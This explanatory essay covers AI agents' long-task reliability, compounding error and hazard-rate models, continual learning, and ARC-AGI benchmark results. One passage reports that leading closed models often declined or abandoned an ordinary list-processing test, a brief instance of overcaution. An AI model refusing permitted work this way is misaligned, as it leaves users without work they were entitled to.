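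### Is long work a separate skill?

A long task might be just a series of short tasks, in which case an AI that has mastered short tasks would only need to keep good notes. Or it might require abilities that short tasks don't, such as noticing in the sixth week that a decision made in the first week was wrong.

METR's typical long task is like debugging a complicated system, where every repair exposes another fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task under METR's definition, because a thousand people could each solve one.

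Early tests suggested that AI lacked an ability needed specifically for long tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these tests. One was RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, in which the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents because they made much better use of the extra time.

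The other test was Vending-Bench, from 2025, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a long period, making simple decisions such as what to order and what to charge. Every model in the original study had some runs in which it began repeating the same useless behaviour and never recovered. These failures were not clearly connected to the model running out of room for its records. They looked like failures of coherence, in which a model that could make each decision well enough was unable to keep making sensible ones over a long run.

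Both results come from older models, with time horizons of about an hour or less. By November 2026, models usually matched or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. But the results still show that being competent at each step doesn't guarantee that an agent will complete the whole task, at least when nothing corrects its course.

A Redwood researcher gave AI agents two very large software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years. With one to two hours' worth of written guidance and occasional reminders, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on the projects. In one case the result came close to an existing commercial product or beat it in some respects, though it had bugs and missing features. The researcher estimated that in March 2026 the 50% horizon was between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to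 check and need few new ideas. That is about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, and the researcher had expected it to be four times.

The agents did this by first writing a large set of tests and then improving the program until it passed them. A bad decision did little harm because a test would eventually fail and the agent would fix the problem. The half-million-line translation that Genewein and colleagues describe had the same advantage, since the old program showed exactly what the new one should do.

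The same setup did much worse on an AI research problem, where the agents had to improve something that experts had already optimised. They made between a few days' and just over a week's worth of progress. They were poor at finding ideas and judging which were worth pursuing, and they spent most of their time on small adjustments. The numbers are rough because they are one person's estimates from their own projects, but the contrast is large, and the length of the work can't explain it.

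Redwood points out that some tasks are easy for the developer to score during training but hard for the AI to check while it works. Redwood's impression is that AI's performance on these tasks is closer to its performance on tasks that nobody can easily check than on fully checkable ones, even though developers can train on them. Being able to test its work along the way seems to help an agent more than having trained on scored examples.

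So long tasks do seem to require something extra, mainly the ability to notice when the work has gone wrong and recover. In software, an agent can rely mostly on tests for this. In a research programme or a new business, it has to rely on its own judgement, which has been improving more slowly. The planning obstacle therefore looks more like a consequence of the evaluation problem than a separate problem. If so, a developer who solved the evaluation problem would also solve most of long-term planning.

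The shortage of long-task data should ease faster in some fields than in others, depending on where the feedback comes from. A model that completes day-long programming tasks half the time can produce thousands of successful records. Its developer can train the next model on those records and then move on to two-day tasks. Cotra pointed out that a fast model in a simulated setting could go through several years' worth of thinking in a few hours. This isn't possible when the feedback has to come from voters, patients or a market.

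An AI developer could complete only three rounds of training in a decade on projects that take three years to show a result. But a chief executive who works for thirty years sees only about ten such results, so people must learn most of what they know about running long projects from shorter ones, from the histories of other people's projects, and from early signs such as a missed deadline or a good engineer resigning. An AI can use all of these too, so slow feedback puts it at a disadvantage to people only if it needs more examples than they do to learn what the signs mean.

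## Why small error rates matter in long tasks

An agent can have a good plan for a long task and still fail because of one small mistake. If every step has to go right, the chances multiply. An agent that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, completes n steps with probability

p^n

If p is 99%, the agent gets through ten steps 90% of the time, a hundred steps 37% of the time and a thousand steps 0.004% of the time. The AI researcher Yann LeCun used similar reasoning in a 2023 talk, with a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". ("Autoregressive" means that a model produces each word from the words before it.)

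Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to argue for optimism. They solve it for the number of steps, H, that an agent can complete with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9% it has the same chance with 693 steps, and at 99.99% with almost 7,000. Once errors are rare, halving the error rate doubles the length of task the agent can complete at the same odds. Going from 100 steps to 200 only requires accuracy per step to rise from 99.3% to 99.65%, a difference that would barely show up in a test of single steps. Scores on short tests can therefore seem to level off while the length of task that models can complete keeps growing exponentially.

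Both arguments assume that the error rate is the same at every step and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Neither is true of real agents, and the second assumption matters more.

### A half-life for AI agents

Real tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured progress through a task in human working time instead. He suggested that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing irrecoverably in each minute of the task, however far it has got. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. The half-life equals its 50% time horizon, T50, and the chance of completing a task of length t is

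S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

Under this formula, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

The best public models had a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours in November 2026. The horizon at a higher success rate p is 27 hours times ln(p)/ln(0.5), which gives 8.7 hours at 80%, about 4 hours at 90% and about 23 minutes at 99%. Each further tenfold cut in the allowed failure rate shortens the horizon about tenfold, so at 99.9% it is just over two minutes. On a 40-hour task, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 36% of the time. A model that can finish some very large projects might therefore still be too unreliable for a half-hour job that nobody will check.

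The formula fitted METR's early data fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The half-life model also shows why compounding errors have not stopped progress. In this model, a longer horizon is equivalent to a lower error rate, so when the horizon grew from one hour to 27 in twenty months, the failure rate per hour of work fell about 27-fold. In METR's original data, the horizon for 80% success grew about as fast as the horizon for 50% success, doubling every 213 days compared with every 212.

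### Most failures come early

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard rate. He had been persuaded by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machines survive. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, it is

S(t) = exp(−ln 2 × (t/T50)^k)

When k is 1, this is the half-life formula. When k is above 1, the hazard rises over time, as it does for a machine part that wears out. When k is below 1, the hazard falls, so the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next hour. Hamilton found that k was significantly below 1 for every model. It was close to 0.6 for most models, with little change as models improved, and about 0.37 for people.

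The table applies several curves to a 50% horizon of 27 hours. The last row uses METR's logistic curve with a slope of 1, which makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task | Success on a 270-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 36% | 0.1% |
| Weibull, typical AI (k = 0.6) | 4.1 hours | 84 seconds | 42% | 6% |
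| Weibull, people's value (k = 0.37) | 1.3 hours | 1 second | 45% | 20% |
| METR's logistic curve | 6.8 hours | 16 minutes | 40% | 9% |

A lower k raises the success rate on very long tasks but reduces it on short ones. Lowering k from 1 to 0.6 makes success on a 270-hour task about sixty times as likely, but cuts the 99% horizon from 23 minutes to less than a minute and a half.

A falling hazard rate might mean that agents recover from mistakes, or that an agent which gets past the start of a task has usually understood it. But it could also come from mixing easy tasks with hard ones. Suppose an agent has a half-life of two hours on half of all tasks and 200 hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon is about 10 hours. A constant hazard rate with that horizon would predict 6% success on 40-hour tasks, but the agent would succeed on 44%, because it would still complete most of the easy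 ones. The overall hazard rate would seem to fall even though it was constant within every task. Ord's original paper pointed this out, and noted the same problem in METR's human results, which combine workers of different ability.

Evidence from real work suggests that this mixing matters. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam calculates that a benchmark-based 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which is therefore 12 minutes. If the hazard rate were constant, an agent that succeeds on 80% of 12-minute tasks would complete less than 4% of three-hour ones. OpenAI's agents complete more than ten times that share, so small errors adding up over time can't be the main reason they fail.

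The kind of work seems to matter more than its length. The same agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but only 25% of those that involved complex code for running trained models. If an agent lacks the skill for a task, checking its work more carefully won't help it succeed.

### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

The 99% horizons in the table range from one second to 23 minutes. Ord reports that the Weibull curve gives 99% horizons one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, although the two curves fit the data almost equally well. He slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible in advance, but concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain.

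More of the same data would not help much. The curves nearly agree where a model succeeds about half the time and METR has plenty of successes and failures. They differ on short tasks, where failures are rare. A model that fails 1% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks in a row, and METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. Its test had about 230 tasks in total, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, so every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

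Rare failures on easy tasks already distort the published figures. METR fits a curve on which success is almost certain for very short tasks, but models occasionally fail even these, and fitting those failures flattens the whole curve. In March, METR (2026) recalculated the results of Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the only change was to count some failures as passes.

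Even the 80% horizon is disputed. METR found that fitting other reasonable curves could double the estimate for recent models, and that errors in the human working times probably make it too low. But *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, argues that the published 80% horizons are about ten times too long because METR's method ignores how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length.

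The curves can also produce absurd estimates far from the data. People in METR's original study succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks. With a k of 0.37, the Weibull curve puts their 99% horizon at about a twentieth of a second. The 84-second estimate for AI comes from the same kind of extrapolation, so it deserves little confidence too.

### Noticing and repairing mistakes

According to research cited by METR, people fail at trivial tasks between once in 200 and once in 100 attempts. At one error per 100 steps, a person who never corrected mistakes would have only a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task correctly. Yet people write books and build bridges, which take many thousands of steps, because they notice most of their mistakes in time to fix them.

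A fairly poor checker can make a large difference. Take an agent that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time. A checker examines every step, catches 90% of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 5% of the right ones. The agent redoes any step that the checker rejects. On each attempt,

chance that the checker accepts a wrong step = 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001

chance that it accepts a right step = 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405

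Only 0.11% of accepted steps are therefore wrong, and the agent completes all hundred steps correctly 90% of the time instead of 37%. Its chance of completing a thousand steps correctly rises from 0.004% to 35%. This takes about 6% more attempts, plus the work of checking.

The example assumes that the checker is equally good at spotting every kind of mistake. Suppose instead that it can never detect half of them, perhaps because it is a copy of the agent and misunderstands the same instruction, but still catches 90% of the rest. The chance of completing a hundred steps then falls from 90% to 56%, and redoing steps more often would not raise it. Checking also helps less when a mistake is found late. An agent that discovers in the last hour that it misread the first instruction may have to start again.

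Running several attempts in parallel has similar limits. If an agent succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent, ten attempts will include at least one success 99.9% of the time. But METR found that GPT-5 failed about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon on every attempt, so more attempts would not have let it complete many more than two-thirds of them. Parallel attempts also require a way to identify the successful one, such as a test suite for a program, and business plans have no such test.

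*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a later version of METR's original paper, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use. Hamilton's nearly constant k seems to conflict with this, since better recovery ought to make the hazard rate fall faster during a task. Both can be true if agents now repair mistakes soon after making them. Most mistakes would then never become failures, which would lower the hazard rate throughout the task without changing how it falls over time.

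### Losing track over thousands of steps

Sinha and colleagues tested how long a model can keep carrying out a plan it has been given. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning.

Nearly all the models did the first addition almost perfectly. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best model in the first group, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, although the smaller ones could already do each step.

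The models also became less accurate as the task went on. This could be because long records are harder to use, but the researchers suspected that the models were also being misled by their own earlier mistakes. To separate the two causes, they edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the record contained no errors, the largest models were still nearly perfect. Accuracy fell as the researchers inserted more errors, and being larger did not protect a model from this effect.

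Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It makes sense for a system that learned by predicting text, because a page full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. The chance of an error at each step therefore rises during a task, and the chance of completing all n steps correctly is lower than p^n. Asking the models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

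Letting the models reason before answering stopped their earlier mistakes from making later ones more likely. Versions of the same models trained to reason at length were unaffected even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. They didn't refer to their earlier answers in their reasoning, and reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the correct result instead of the most likely continuation.

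Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps models could do in one go. DeepSeek-V3 managed only about six with 80% reliability, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one error every 10,000 steps, far fewer than a person would make on trivial work. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and several generations have followed.

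A newer test, *Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026), took this help away. It had seven models with downloadable weights work through long lists, doing sums, sorting identifiers, looking up words or rearranging tables. As the combined length of input and output grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, average accuracy fell by 62.8%. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, went from 91% of items correct to 55%. At the longest length, it produced 41 perfect documents out of 240, and four of the seven models produced none.

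The mistakes often came from losing track of lines rather than from failing at the operation itself. When sorting, for example, a model might return a properly sorted list of the wrong identifiers. Removing the line numbers cut accuracy on sorting and word lookup by about two-thirds. The researchers recommend numbering the items and splitting long jobs into small pieces.

DeepSeek's 41 perfect documents are evidence against simple compounding. Each document had hundreds or thousands of items, so with 55% accuracy and independent errors, the chance of even one perfect document would be practically zero. The errors must have been concentrated in certain documents, most likely those with harder operations or no line numbers.

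These results are weak evidence of how the best agents would do such a job. Willette and colleagues turned reasoning off and gave the models no tools, and they left out the leading closed models, which often declined the task or stopped early. An agent with access to a computer would write a short program that sorts the list without losing track of its position.

### Consistency and knowing when an answer is wrong

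*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, Princeton University, 2026) tested 15 models released over about two years, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents answered research questions that needed web searches and several steps of reasoning, and handled simulated requests from airline customers. They did each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were in their results.

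Accuracy rose sharply over the period, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks, which are more structured, and barely at all on the research questions. Agents handled broken tools well, but some performed worse when a request was reworded without changing its meaning, such as "end my plan" in place of "cancel my subscription". Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task.

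Part of this gap between accuracy and reliability comes from how consistency is defined. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that fails all five of its attempts scores 1, the maximum, while a better one that succeeds in four of five scores 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues chose this definition to measure reliability separately from ability. But how errors compound over a long task depends on how often an agent fails for any reason, and that rate has been falling.

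The results on confidence matter more for long tasks. Newer models are better calibrated, meaning that when they report 80% confidence, they are right closer to 80% of the time. They have improved less at discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to their successes than to their failures. Discrimination has generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the research questions, where some of the latest models do worse than older ones.

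An agent can be well calibrated and still unable to discriminate between its correct and incorrect results. If it succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which results to check. If an agent guesses a fact it doesn't know, and is as confident in the guess as in what it does know, it will base its next ten steps on the guess. Recovery depends on spotting which step is doubtful, so poor discrimination on open-ended questions is a more serious weakness than inconsistency.

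### How reliable superintelligence has to be

Superintelligence only has to be more reliable than the best humans, who often fail at long projects. In METR's original data, people succeeded on only a little over 20% of tasks that took around 12 hours. The half-life model, which assumes a constant hazard rate, would have predicted about 6%.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring AI against the reliability of METR's human workers instead of a fixed 50% or 80% success rate. Its horizon is the longest task on which a model is more reliable than those workers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The paper forecast that AI would reach the human level in roughly 2026 or 2027.

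That comparison probably overstates how well AI does relative to people. METR notes that its workers often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, and they were competent professionals rather than the best in their fields. Counting human failures also raises estimates of AI ability on METR's usual measure, though by less. ErnestScribbler found that it lengthens models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because failed attempts suggest that a task is longer than the successful times imply.

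Reliability also matters more when a failure has worse consequences. In research, one success can make up for many failures, as it did with OpenAI's mathematics results. Most experiments in AI research fail, so an agent with a modest success rate could speed the work up considerably, provided someone or something can recognise the successes. METR estimates that when errors are serious and results are hard to verify, a task is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar distinction between assisting people and replacing them. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can be a good assistant, because a person reviews its work, but it may be unacceptable when it works alone.

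The strictest reliability standards are far beyond any individual human. American aviation regulators, for example, aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. Airlines get close by combining pilots with instruments, checklists, maintenance crews and air traffic controllers, which can catch some of one another's mistakes. A company of AI agents could be organised in the same way, so superintelligence does not require a single model that almost never errs.

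One disadvantage of such a company is that its reviewers may all miss the same errors. If three human reviewers each miss 10% of errors independently, only one error in a thousand gets past all three. But if three copies of the same model all miss the same 10%, the second and third reviews add nothing. Developers can reduce the overlap by using models with different training, or by relying on outside checks such as tests, measurements and people. Outside checks are plentiful in software, but in strategy or diplomacy the only available reviewer may be another copy of the model that made the mistake.

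## Learning on the job, and whether current methods are enough

Employees usually make fewer similar mistakes within days of being corrected. A deployed AI model's parameters don't change while it works, so a correction helps with the next task only if it is passed on some other way. Some researchers consider this the most important difference between today's models and human workers, and a few conclude that developers need a fundamentally different method.

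### What a deployed model keeps

A model works from its context, which is all the text available to it, including its instructions, the files it has opened and the record of its earlier steps. It can learn a good deal from this text, such as a user's preferences or the rules of an unfamiliar game. But the context has a maximum length and disappears when the session ends. If a long task fills the context, the program running the model either deletes the oldest part or replaces it with a summary. Developers call the second method compaction.

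Notes last longer because an agent can save what it has learned in a file. A later session can load the file or search a large collection for relevant passages (retrieval). People can read and correct these notes, but the notes only help if the model wrote down the right thing, finds it again and can act on it.

A developer can also train the model further, which changes its parameters, or weights. This can teach a skill that nobody knows how to put into words. However, the same weights serve many skills, so training only on a new task can make the model worse at old ones. Suppose a tiny model multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results. Both weights are 1, so for the inputs (1, 1) it correctly answers 2. A new task requires the answer 3 for the inputs (1, 0). Training on that task alone raises the first weight to 3 and leaves the second unchanged, because the second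 input is zero. The model now gets the new task right but answers 4 on the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, but training finds them only if the training data include both.

Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Developers can avoid most of it by mixing old examples into the new training, but this makes each update more expensive. 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远* is a Chinese news report on a conversation between AI researchers in September 2026. In it, Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, says that a model that learns by imitating examples starts to lose general abilities after hundreds of small updates for a single company or task. Reinforcement learning changes the weights much less, so the model forgets less, but it also picks up little new knowledge. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra adds that a model under continuous training eventually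 stops improving, which is why developers keep starting again from a new one.

### Patel's argument of June 2025

Dwarkesh Patel argued in an essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that large companies were making little use of AI because the models could not improve on the job, which is what makes employees valuable. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and he rated their work five out of ten. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked, but a model stayed about as good as it was on the first day.

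Patel compared the problem to teaching the saxophone without letting any student practise. When one student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student tries to play from the notes alone. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become. Models did improve within a session, but they lost the improvement when it ended. After Patel rewrote a bad paragraph and showed a model the result, its next suggestions were often good, but in the next session he had to start again. Summaries also lost important details. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sometimes undid an improvement because its summary had left out the reason for it.

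He guessed that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that one could learn any white-collar job as quickly as a person by 2032. Once that happened, he expected AI to suddenly become far more valuable, because copies of a model working in a thousand offices could pool everything they learned.

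Two replies to the essay questioned how deep the problem was. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought that people mostly learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to what reinforcement learning does. He thought models were worse than people at judging their own results and learned less from each one, but that these were differences of degree and were shrinking. He also suspected that ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) would have solved Patel's podcast problems if anyone had made it easy to use. Daniel Kokotajlo expected developers to retrain their models on records of real work weekly and then daily. He gave even odds of human-like learning by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to be speeding up the research by then.

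### What has changed since

Kokotajlo's intermediate stage has partly arrived. O'Neill described how Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, tests an updated version of its Composer model every five hours and releases it only if it does better on an internal benchmark. Coding suits this approach because users constantly produce results that a program can check. A single model for all users presumably learns what works for most of them rather than what one editor wants.

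Notes have improved as well. *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a recording of the September conversation, includes an advertisement for an agent that Patel's team uses. The agent reads a file of his preferences, suggests edits and sends him candidate clips, one of the jobs that had frustrated him in 2025. An advertisement is poor evidence of quality, though, and two months later Patel still maintained that no model could be his video editor. In the September conversation, Millidge said continual learning was one of the things that could prevent superintelligence by 2036 if it proved extremely hard, though he thought this unlikely.

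In November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects superintelligence by 2030 and possibly as soon as 2027. Earlier in the year, he would have put it at least the better part of a decade away. By superintelligence he means AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which the AI Futures Project would call a TED-AI. He has not withdrawn his argument about learning. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) repeats that models lack basic learning abilities and are worse than people at almost everything. But he no longer thinks this hinders the automation of AI research, which he thinks offers plenty of results that a program can score. He argues that automated researchers would then make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and that this progress would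 include the missing learning abilities. His argument is close to Kokotajlo's reply of seventeen months earlier.

One of the scores Patel suggests is how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. If the ability to learn can be scored this way, developers can train models for it and use it to compare algorithms. However, testing whether an AI has learned an editor's taste over six months takes the full six months, compared with an afternoon for a game.

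### The case that a new idea is needed

Some researchers make the stronger claim that large networks trained mainly on human data can never reach general intelligence, no matter how much developers enlarge them. Three well-known versions of this claim rest on quite different arguments.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects to the phrase "continual learning" because he thinks all learning is continual. In Sequoia Capital's October 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He thinks the rest involves an agent that has a goal, acts, and learns from what happens to it. Sutton and Javed's "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent knows is an approximation that it must keep updating. They therefore consider synthetic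 data a big mistake. But Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", and he and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build a trillion-parameter system that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a brain uses.

The big world hypothesis is a good reason to think that a useful agent must keep taking in new information, but a weaker reason to think that the information must go into the weights. For example, a delivery agent with frozen weights can read about today's roadworks in its context and plan around them. Notes are less likely to be enough for a skill like playing the saxophone, where the learner needs practice more than facts.

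Yann LeCun argues that models trained on text lack a world model, an internal picture of how things behave, and that making them larger will not give them one. The newsletter *AGI Forecasting* reports that he thinks current AI lacks even the intelligence of a cat, which can find its way around a room, remember things and plan a sequence of actions. A cat does this with a world model, which lets it predict, for example, what will happen if it jumps.

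Yuan and Chua (2026), in *Situation Perception*, work out a similar position in more detail. They distinguish between two predictions:

P(next state | current state) and P(next state | current state, do(action))

Some predictions can be learned by watching, while others require knowing what an action would cause. For example, a falling barometer is a good sign of rain, but pushing the needle down with a finger does not make it rain. Yuan and Chua argue that a superintelligence needs the second kind of prediction, together with compressed long-term memory and the ability to choose informative experiments. They propose a test in which an AI must play an unfamiliar game without a manual, work out the rules by acting and failing, and revise them when they stop working.

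François Chollet criticises the way the field measures progress. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he thinks the success of ever-larger models blurred the difference between having memorised many skills and being able to handle a completely new problem. In 2024 he accused OpenAI of setting back progress towards AGI by five to ten years (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). The Decoder reports that he favours combining deep learning, which recognises patterns quickly, with symbolic reasoning, which works through explicit rules, so that a system can put together a new solution for each new task.

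Many researchers shared these doubts in early 2025. In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The sample was 475 people, 67% of them academics and 19% from companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The Decoder reports that 60% expected human-like thinking to need methods that were at least half symbolic.

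The survey question behind the 76% was about scaling alone and mentioned no date, so the figure is not a forecast of long timelines, though people often cite it as one. Someone who expected better memory and more reinforcement learning to produce AGI by 2027 could consistently have answered "very unlikely". The survey also predates most of the progress in reasoning models.

### What the ARC-AGI tests measure

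Chollet designed an unusually clear test of his claim, the ARC-AGI benchmark, and introduced the first version in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. The tasks are supposed to be easy for people and to reward working out a rule more than knowing facts. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the organisation that runs the benchmarks, two people scored 97% and 98% on the first version's private tasks. In the harder ARC-AGI-2, each task was solved by at least two members of the public, out of up to ten who tried it.

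ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come with no instructions. A player has to explore, guess the goal, work out the rules and make a plan. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organisation tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. Models are scored against this baseline, so a model that finishes only after a lot of blind trial and error scores badly. People solved every game, but not everyone solved each one. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

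GPT-4.5 scored only about 10% on the first version of ARC-AGI. In 2025, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* used o3's result to help argue against AGI arriving very soon. The table combines that result with a figure for December 2025 from a Fast Company article, quoted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, and the 2026 scores in ARC Prize's *Results*.

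| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | o3 | 3% | – |
| December 2025 | Best systems | 40–50% | – |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 100% |

Much of the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores between July and September came from a change in the test setup rather than a gain in intelligence. The official setup in July discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game again at every turn. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages instead of deleting them raised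 the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also wrote about a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended its setup by arguing that a common standard keeps comparisons between companies fair. ARC Prize now publishes results for both standard and adapted setups. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with the setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The amount of reasoning mattered little in the adapted setup, where Astra scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting. In the standard setup, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports near-perfect play from Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.2%, though the company was promoting its own agent software.

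The weights were the same in each comparison, so much of the apparent inability to learn came from lost memory. This supports the hope that context and notes can do much of what continual learning is meant to do.

### What passing shows

Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games. It had to discover what its actions caused in worlds it had not seen, which is roughly what Yuan and Chua had proposed testing with games three months earlier. Astra's performance is hard to reconcile with the view that models only retrieve memorised skills, or that they cannot form a usable model of an unfamiliar environment.

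Some evidence still supports Chollet's suspicion. He told Fast Company that companies had raised their ARC-AGI-2 scores by "preemptive brute forcing", which means trying to guess every kind of task in advance and training on them all. He predicted that the same would happen with ARC-AGI-3 at greater expense. If high scores on ARC-AGI-2's grids had come purely from a general ability to learn, they should have carried over reasonably well to ARC-AGI-3's games, but often they did not. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026. The test setup may explain some of that gap, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

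The games also leave out most of what Patel was complaining about. They are short, with fixed rules and definite goals. No game has a client whose taste takes months to learn, and playing one doesn't change the model's weights. ARC Prize stated when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Sceptics had made the same point about earlier versions, for instance in *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, so they are not changing their standard by repeating it now. But that post also relied on GPT models' flat scores on ARC-AGI-2, which have since risen.

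### Is it still the same method?

GPT-6 Astra played the games by turning them into symbols. Its notes recorded objects, coordinates and planned moves in a compact shorthand it had invented. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, added a second for combat and a third for moving guards, and checked the programs' predictions against what happened. ARC Prize (2026) awarded a prize to an entry that works in a similar way, in which a much smaller open model treats each game as a programming problem and solves it by writing and running Python.

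Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls this extraordinarily vindicating, because he has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models and a leading product was now building them. Defenders of current methods can answer that nobody added a symbolic reasoning module. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, a network learned to write useful symbols by training on text and code and then on tasks that rewarded success. The 60% of survey respondents who expected symbolic methods to matter could claim to have been right, and so could people who expected large networks to succeed.

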